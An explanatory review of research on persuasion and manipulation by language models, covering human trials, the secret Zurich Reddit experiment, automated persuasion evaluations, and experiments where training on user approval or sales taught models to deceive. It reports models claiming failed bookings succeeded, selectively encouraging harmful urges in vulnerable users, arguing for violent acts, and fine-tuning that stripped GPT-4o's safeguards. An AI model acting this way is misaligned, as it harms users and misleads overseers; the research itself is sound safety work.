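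Under explicit steering, Gemini was told to use guilt, fear and similar tactics, which may not be the most effective way to persuade. The best evidence on what works comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Its researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The experiments ended in May 2025, so the models are now old, but the study is still useful for comparing methods.

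| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.43 |

Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training differed more in persuasiveness than the 3.19 points the study would predict for two models if one had used a hundred times as much computation in its initial training.

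For the second method in the table, the researchers used 56,283 conversations with known opinion changes to train a model to predict from the text how far a participant's opinion had moved. In each new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the predicting model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 percentage points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A propagandist could therefore get much of the benefit of a leading model from a free one, without a company monitoring its use.

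The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers tried seven other strategies, and telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic prompt. Some well-known techniques, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic prompt. Google's results with explicit steering may therefore understate how persuasive Gemini could be if someone told it to use whatever worked.

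Greater persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% of them accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

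The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims, apparently because the model runs out of accurate ones. A large Llama model told to make up information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true.

This is relevant to emergent manipulation because the model was asked for facts and nobody asked it for false ones. False claims can count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, but they are not among the eight cues, so a chatbot that persuaded people with invented figures could have a propensity score close to zero.

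### Models against paid human persuaders

For misuse, an important comparison is between models and the people an attacker could otherwise hire. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money for success. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and they also earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with Claude or a human persuader, both instructed to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

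| Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader wanted | Claude | Paid humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| When it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |
| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |

These figures include people who would have picked the same answer unaided, so they overstate how many people the persuaders influenced. The differences between Claude and the human persuaders are more informative. Claude's lead was about three times as large when misleading people as when helping them, but its lead when helping could have been at most about 15 percentage points, because the human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time.

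Quiz questions have an advantage over political ones because each answer is right or wrong, so researchers can measure whether persuasion left people worse informed. Liu and colleagues found that Claude reduced quiz takers' accuracy when it argued for wrong answers and increased it when it argued for right ones. Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Quiz takers may have learned that Claude was unreliable. A model that was nearly always right and misled them only once might keep their trust for longer.

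Hackenburg and colleagues ran a newer and larger set of trials that compared AI models with stronger human opponents. The trials included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people and used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first two studies, the AI models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people by 5.6, and 56 elite debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

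The researchers then tried to find out what the debaters lacked. They gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another condition, the researchers made the AI write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as the debaters, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

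Speed and volume therefore seem to explain the model's lead. An unrestricted model sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to send 54. The model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when restricted. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

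These results apply to typed conversation, where a fast writer has an advantage. A fraudster on the telephone could not use 294 words at a time. The format affects other comparisons too. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants watched a human persuader in a video of 30 to 60 seconds but could chat with a model for up to 500 seconds, so any lead for the model could partly reflect the extra time. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results vary widely across studies comparing models with people, and that differences in context explain much of the variation.

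### From opinions to actions

Most of these results come from people's answers on a rating scale. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured whether people signed real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, the 14,779 British participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

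The model increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported it. The information prompt did well at changing opinions but raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight prompts. A prompt that let the model combine every strategy raised signing by 23.7 points.

The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. But the first study compared only 15 combinations of model and prompt, so its result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The difference between prompts is firmer evidence that persuading people to change their attitudes works differently from persuading them to act.

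Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either.

Shopping is closer to the bank example. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a sponsored product 26.8% of the time when a chatbot only listed sponsored products first. When the chatbot was told to promote them, the figure was 55.5%, even though the researchers had warned participants about promotion and labelled the products as sponsored. People who had chosen a product after persuasion were also no more willing to swap it for cash than people who had chosen freely.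 A disclosure on the bank's website might therefore do little to protect its customer.

### Why small effects need large samples

An effect of 2 percentage points can matter if a chatbot has enough users, but detecting it takes a very large experiment.

Suppose 50% of a control group would move their money anyway and the chatbot raises this to 52%. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

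√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

where *p*₁ is 0.50 and *p*₂ is 0.52. At the conventional 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an experiment to reach that mark 80% of the time (known as 80% power), the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

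*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With these numbers, *n* = 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed.

| True change from 50% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
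| 1 point | 39,200 |

Akbulut and colleagues had about 370 people per group in each of their nine experiments, enough to detect a change of about 10 points. Detecting a 2-point change in all nine would take about 265,000 participants. At £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary people to act as persuaders, a 20-minute session costs £4 per person, so wages would total about £1 million. A developer would have to pay that again for each new model. Differences between two models would be even harder to detect, since they are likely to be smaller than the difference between either model and a card.

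Researchers can use fewer participants if they measure opinions on a scale before and after the conversation. Someone's earlier answer predicts most of their later one, and removing that predictable part leaves less noise. If the correlation between the two answers is ρ, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by about four fifths. Velez and colleagues used such an adjustment to estimate their covert effect at 0.034 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.018. Without it, the standard error would have been about 0.04, larger than the effect. The adjustment helps less with actions such as signing a petition, because there is usually no earlier signature to compare.

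### What the trials can and cannot show

A well-run trial of this kind gives good evidence that the conversation caused the change, and a reasonable estimate of how large the change was on average. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect still detectable five to ten months later would not easily be explained by participants telling researchers what they seem to want to hear, which is a common suspicion. The real petitions and donations also count against that explanation.

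The trials are less informative about long relationships with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the average conversation took nine minutes. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may trust it far more than a new user does, or may have learned when to ignore it. Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign that the chatbot's influence grew over the eight weeks of their field experiment. But they paid people to use a new product, which is quite different from using a companion one has chosen.

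The stakes were also low. Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and small bonuses because, they write, it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm. People have no settled opinion of an invented fund, which probably makes them easier to persuade. The researchers also barred participants in the policy experiments from leaving the browser window, so they wouldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. A real customer could look up the bank's fund or ask her daughter about it. But someone frightened about money or illness may be more susceptible than a crowd worker deciding what to do with a dollar.

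Participants in these trials had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers had usually paid them to discuss the subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and gave some of the chatbots hidden instructions to present it favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, five times as much as when the chatbot had to wait for an opening to mention basic income. The comparison is rough because the issues differed, but it suggests that paying people to discuss the subject increases the effect. Outside a trial, a manipulator would first have to get people talking about it.

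In all of these experiments, someone told the model to persuade, so the results are much better evidence about misuse than about emergent manipulation.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of the discussion site Reddit without telling them they were in an experiment. They chose the forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. According to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, the researchers created 13 accounts for the purpose. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that their bots posted more than a thousand comments and posed as, among others, a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment to its users in April 2025.

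The news site iAfrica reported that, in a draft of the findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often other users marked their view as changed. No user had said they suspected AI was involved. The instructions to the models also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, presumably to stop the models from refusing.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret. People go to that forum to hear opposing arguments, so they may be unusually open to them. The bots also claimed experiences they could not have had. A reader persuaded by a bot posing as a trauma counsellor may have been influenced more by the false identity than by the argument.

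The researchers admitted to the moderators that they had broken the forum's ban on AI comments. They argued in an email, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Their argument has some merit, because people who know about a test may behave differently. But the forum's users could not decline to take part, and some may have told a fictitious counsellor about real trauma. Akbulut and colleagues also deceived their participants, but those participants had agreed to join a study, risked at most a few dollars and learned the truth at the end of the session.

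The university's ethics committee had warned that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, though its advice was not legally binding. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the researchers did not follow the recommendations, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews.

Velez and colleagues found a partial alternative. Their participants agreed to join a study and knew they might see persuasive content, but not when or on what subject. Getting this consent made the experiment somewhat less realistic. The Zurich experiment was more realistic, but the researchers decided not to publish after the outcry, as 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported, so other scientists cannot check their figures.

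## Automated tests with simulated users and model judges

An automated test replaces the human participants with a language model. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model would pressure the bank's customer into buying the fund. The tester writes a scenario with facts such as the fund's fees and the customer's $50,000, and gives the tested model an instruction, perhaps to get her to invest. A second model, the simulated user, plays the customer from a short description of her as retired, cautious and fond of her grandchildren. A program then passes messages between the two models for a set number of turns.

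The tester can score the conversation in several ways. A third model, the judge, can decide whether each reply fits a given definition of manipulation. The simulated customer can rate her willingness to invest before and after the conversation. A fixed rule can also check for an outcome, such as whether she agreed to transfer the money. The tester repeats the test over many scenarios and averages the scores. The judge's labels measure propensity, while the other two scores are only proxies for efficacy, because the customer is simulated.

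*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review of 30 automated methods, gives the usual reasons for preferring them to trials with people, which are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. A full run of the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts*, covers 600 topics in about ten minutes. A developer can therefore repeat such a test on every version of a model. Developers can also use simulated users to test for behaviour that would be indefensible to try on people, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to join a terrorist group.

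### OpenAI's three tests

OpenAI once used three tests of this general kind to help decide how risky a new model was. One of them, ChangeMyView, was named after the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers later ran their experiment. OpenAI had models reply to existing posts from the forum and compared their replies with those people had written. Human raters judged the arguments, so the test was only partly automatic. GPT-3.5 ranked at the 38th percentile of human replies and o1, released in 2024, in the high 80s. OpenAI would have considered the 95th percentile clearly superhuman.

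The other two were games between models. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and has instructions to use it rationally. In MakeMeSay, the tested model has a secret codeword, such as "crate", and must get GPT-4o to say it first. The tested model wins only if GPT-4o then cannot guess the codeword.

The GPT-4.5 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, shows that a model's ranking can depend on the test and how it is scored (OpenAI, 2025). In MakeMePay, GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model. But deep research, OpenAI's research agent, obtained the most money, 21% of the total available. GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only $2 or $3. In MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 won 72% of games, while deep research won 24%, fewer than GPT-4o.

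The games also differ from the threat models they represent. Fraud victims have more to lose than the imaginary money in one game, and saying a word such as "crate", the goal of the other, is harmless. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion risks also depend on personalisation, distribution and exposure over time. The influence operations it had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which neither game measures.

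ChangeMyView appeared in OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* but not among the persuasion tests for GPT-4.5. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasive capabilities, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). Academic researchers still use the two games. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine automated tests, including both games.

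### Scoring attempts instead of success

The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. Kowal and colleagues count a message as an attempt if its apparent goal is to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. They argue that a message that fails on one person may work on another, and that on a subject like terrorism even a low success rate could do serious harm. They also doubt that simulated users change their minds as people do, and counting attempts makes the result less dependent on whether they do.

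In each three-round conversation, the tested model is instructed to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. GPT-4o also judges whether each message attempts to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals. There are 100 statements in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone would consider harmful, such as kidnapping.

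All ten models in the main comparison argued for the harmless statements. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue on some controversial subjects and for undermining human control. Even on the most harmful acts, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user about 30% of the time. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user to carry out 59 of the 100 harmful acts, but refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training apparently covered assistance with crimes much better than encouragement to commit them.

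Kowal and colleagues then removed most of GPT-4o's safeguards by training it on further examples through OpenAI's own customisation service.

| Type of harmful act | GPT-4o attempted | GPT-4o refused | Attempted after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 83% | 16% | 100% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 32% | 100% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 38% | 93% |
| Sexual assault | 54% | 39% | 99% |
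| Torture | 91% | 9% | 100% |

These models are now old, and refusal rates can change quickly. A developer can evidently fix low refusal rates once someone has measured them. According to the researchers' summary, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), they told Google about their results, and by August 2025 the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme acts than earlier versions.

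The test is well suited to studying misuse, because it measures whether a model complies with requests for harmful persuasion. It is less informative about manipulation, since it counts even an honest argument that light travels faster than sound, or a fair case for a controversial policy, as an attempt. Kowal and colleagues also acknowledge that openly asking a model to undermine human control is quite different from a misaligned model building trust over time and hiding what it is doing.

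### Whether models have a general tendency to manipulate

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments to see whether some models are generally more manipulative than others. If so, one good test would be enough to rank them.

| Environment | The tested model's task | What the researchers scored | Strongest influence |
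|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | State how much it values tokens that two players will split | Overstating the value by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Debate | Argue the false side to three model jurors | Change in the jurors' beliefs | Difficulty |
| Village Commons | Share tokens with five other players or keep them | Share of tokens kept | Framing |
| Sales | Answer a buyer's five factual questions | Misleading or false answers | Difficulty |
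| Committee | Rate four candidates while secretly linked to one | Bias towards that candidate | Difficulty |
| Inbox Triage | Sort 20 emails, with a hidden instruction to play down one topic | Important emails on that topic left unseen | Framing |

The tests varied the framing, incentive and difficulty in each environment. The framing instructed the model to be honest, was neutral, or explicitly permitted manipulation. The incentive ranged from none to high. Difficulty depended on how far the model could get by being honest. Selling a defective product is harder than selling a good one, for example, because telling the truth about the defect loses the sale.

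The researchers ranked the models in each environment by their scores under explicit permission and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs of the first five environments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, kept almost all its tokens in Village Commons but gave misleading or false answers to only 19% of the buyer's questions. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable propensity to manipulate.

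That conclusion seems a little strong. With six models, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.45 when the true value is zero, so each one is weak evidence. The scores also measure different things. The Debate score measures efficacy, and keeping tokens in Village Commons is selfish but hardly manipulative unless the model has misled the other players. The correlations could therefore be low even if models have a stable tendency to manipulate, because some of the scores may fail to measure it. The low correlations are still a good reason for developers not to infer a model's behaviour in one setting from its score in another.

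The effect of incentives varied between tasks, so a bank could not safely assume that mentioning sales targets to its chatbot is harmless. Telling the model that it would earn 100 points per sale, and that this was its main measure of performance, made almost no difference to how often it misled buyers. In Bargaining, where lying reduced the model's actual payoff, most models lied much less as the penalty rose. Zaman and colleagues infer that incentives matter only when they change the structure of the task. But in Committee, where the incentive was also only a sentence in the instructions, it had a substantial effect, and in Inbox Triage it affected Gemini and Grok about as much as the framing did.

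Zaman and colleagues do not think the behaviour they observed poses substantial harm in the near term. Rates varied widely, and the highest ones required explicit permission to manipulate, which models rarely receive in deployed products. This is reasonable reassurance about ordinary products but not about misuse, since a fraudster would give that permission. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which played down the unwelcome topic about a fifth of the time even when told never to let a message's topic affect how it was handled. The researchers did not measure whether the models recognised that they were being tested, and such recognition could have made them behave better than they would in use.

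### Simulated users compared with people

A simulated user is useful for measuring persuasion only if it responds roughly as a person would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this on r/changemyview, where posters mark replies that changed their view. The study assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models then played the poster and judged, in that role, whether each reply had changed their view.

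The models were wrong on 41% to 46% of replies, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had persuaded the real author, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that had not. The same persuader would therefore look weaker with GLM-4.7 as the simulated user than with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The pattern of errors is a particular problem for tests of manipulation because the models gave less weight than people do to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. A simulated customer might ignore a remark about her grandchildren that would have moved a real customer, and then trust an invented expert. Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the simulated user in two of their tests,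 the rankings stayed similar (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83), but two simulated users can agree because they share faults.

The Reddit result may exaggerate the problem. Whether one reply changes one stranger's mind depends on things that can't be learned from any text, and people might also predict it badly. A simulated user could be wrong about individuals and still give a fair estimate of the average effect. But other comparisons are not encouraging. Anthropic tried to automate its own persuasion study in 2024 and found that models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments" (quoted in *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*). *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports a large discrepancy between a simulated study and a repeat of it with people, although the task did not involve persuasion.

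Simulation can also change the tested model's behaviour. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with people. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, GPT-4o refused to argue for harmful acts 28% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Results still depend on the simulated user when an evaluation counts attempts to persuade, though less than when it counts successes.

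### Model judges compared with human raters

Judges have done better than simulated users in these checks, perhaps because recognising an argument is easier than predicting its effect. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

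Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when one label is common. If 95% of messages were attempts, a judge that labelled everything an attempt would agree with people 95% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

| Comparison | Simple agreement | Kappa |
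|---|---|---|
| Attempt to Persuade Eval: judge and people, all topics sampled | 84% | 0.66 |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval: judge and people, harmful acts | 77% | 0.55 |
| Choosing the more persuasive of two texts: judge and people | 77% | 0.62 |
| Eight simulated authors and the real authors on Reddit | 54–59% | 0.08–0.18 |

Dementaviciute and colleagues used model judges in three tests, but human verdicts were available for only one, which is the source of the third row. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, the human raters agreed at a kappa of 0.57 overall, so the judge did about as well as could be expected. On harmful acts, the topics that matter most, the raters agreed at a kappa of 0.76, and the judge fell well short of that.

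Replacing the judge changed the results moderately. For the same conversations, five judges put GPT-4o's rate of attempts on harmful acts between 56% and 65%, or between 57% and 74% when Gemini played the user. Every rate was above half, but if a developer had set a threshold at 60%, whether GPT-4o passed would have depended on the judge.

Judges were much worse at grading strength. When Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at a given intensity on a 100-level scale, the judge identified the level no better than chance and repeatedly chose certain levels, such as 85. Precise-looking scores out of 100 from model judges are therefore suspect. None of these checks measures how well a judge can tell manipulation from honest persuasion, which is harder than telling whether a message is trying to persuade.

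A fixed rule can replace the model judge, but it can also fail. Zaman and colleagues' rule for Sales matched a human reader on all 30 answers they checked. Their rule for working out which candidate a committee member was supporting matched only 76.9% of the time, and they dropped it.

### What a single score can mean

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran their nine tests on the same fifteen models, with the same simulated user and the same judge wherever a test needed one. Eight of the tests gave consistent results across two halves of the data. But the model rankings from those eight tests had an average correlation of only 0.25 with one another, and zero among the five most advanced models, so the tests do not measure the same thing.

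Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. A low score could therefore mean that a model cannot manipulate or that it refuses to. Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

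Some refusals are harder to spot. One test asks the model to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead. If corrections never persuade anyone of the false claim, the score is roughly

score = (1 − *d*) × *s*

where *d* is the share of paragraphs in which the model declines and *s* is its success rate in the rest. When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the false claim, it convinced the simulated user 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its score would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A hypothetical model that declined 12% of the time and had the median success rate would score 55%, although it is much less persuasive when it tries.

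The 91% may somewhat overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model may have declined the hardest claims. It is still arguably the more important figure for misuse, since an attacker who gets past the refusals can use the model's full ability. The 33% is more relevant to ordinary users, though even that figure comes from a model instructed to mislead.

Developers can separate ability from willingness by testing a model before its final safety training, when it is less likely to refuse. Outside researchers usually have only the released version, but they can at least count refusals and corrections separately, as Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend, and use several tasks that match the threat they are worried about.

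## Experiments on manipulation that no one requested

Telling a model to persuade someone can't show whether it would manipulate people without being asked. Some researchers instead train a model towards an ordinary goal, such as pleasing its users, and examine what it learns. Others put an already trained model in a situation where manipulation would help with a task, and observe what it does.

### Training on users' approval

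*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports in full the thumbs-up experiments that Carroll had described. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly in most of the chosen settings. Other models played the users and rated Llama's replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama to produce more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, had it talk to users again, and repeated this until its ratings stopped rising.

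| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Describes a harmful urge, such as drug use, and likes to hear support for it | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
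| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme, although nobody had asked for it. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned it too. In the booking setting, users tended to give a thumbs down when they heard about an error, so the training reinforced responses that avoided mentioning one.

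Every user in these first experiments rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic because many people who confess to a drug problem don't want encouragement. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. A few users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when the gullible users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to pick them out from details about their character and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

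A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the 2% approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of honest advice.

| What the model does | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2% |
| Advises everyone honestly | 98% |
| Encourages the 2% and advises the rest honestly | 100% |

Honest advice gets nearly all the available approval, but training still rewards the model for gaining the last two points, which it can do only by treating vulnerable users differently. A personalised chatbot has the information to do this. A model trained on paid workers' ratings usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

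The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings, which a judge that looked only for lies would have recorded as an improvement. But it learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

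Existing tests were poor at detecting the problem. The trained models' scores often barely changed on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training. Adding safety examples even improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour. Model judges could recognise cruder forms of this behaviour, but only in conversations like those used in training, which an outside tester would not have.

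The researchers also let a model write private notes before replying. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The notes are therefore weak evidence about whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. Franklin and colleagues favour a behavioural notion of intent, under which the systematic difference in how the model treated the two groups matters more than its stated reasons.

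These experiments show that training on user ratings can make a model manipulative, but they don't show how often commercial training does so. The users were simulated and the models were small. The advice setting also assumed that people who take up a harmful activity enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. The concern still extends to commercial models. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o.

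### Training for sales, votes and attention

A company might prefer to train its chatbot on sales figures instead of ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, and were told to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, 20 simulated readers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. The table gives results for a slightly more successful variant, on average, in which they also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

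| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
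| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose in both models. Overall, harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. In one sales pitch, a trained model said a watch case was silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

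The headline figures make the effect look larger than it was. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The paper's summary also combines results from different models, putting Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation.

Some of the increases are also too small to distinguish from chance. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Llama's misrepresentations rose from about 23 to 27. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to explain by chance.

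El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). That is close to the simulated figure, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. But the check covered only sales, where the evidence of increased deception is weakest. We don't know whether real readers would have rewarded Qwen's disinformation as the simulated ones did.

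### The chance of missing a vulnerable minority

A model that manipulates only 2% of its users is hard to catch. If a model manipulates a share *p* of users and a tester draws *n* users at random, the chance that the test includes none of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.02 and 50 users, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. With 150 users it falls to about 5%.

| Share of users the model manipulates | Chance that 50 users include none of them | Chance that 150 users include none of them | Users needed for a 95% chance of including one |
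|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Almost zero | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 5% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 47% | 598 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 98.5% | About 30,000 |

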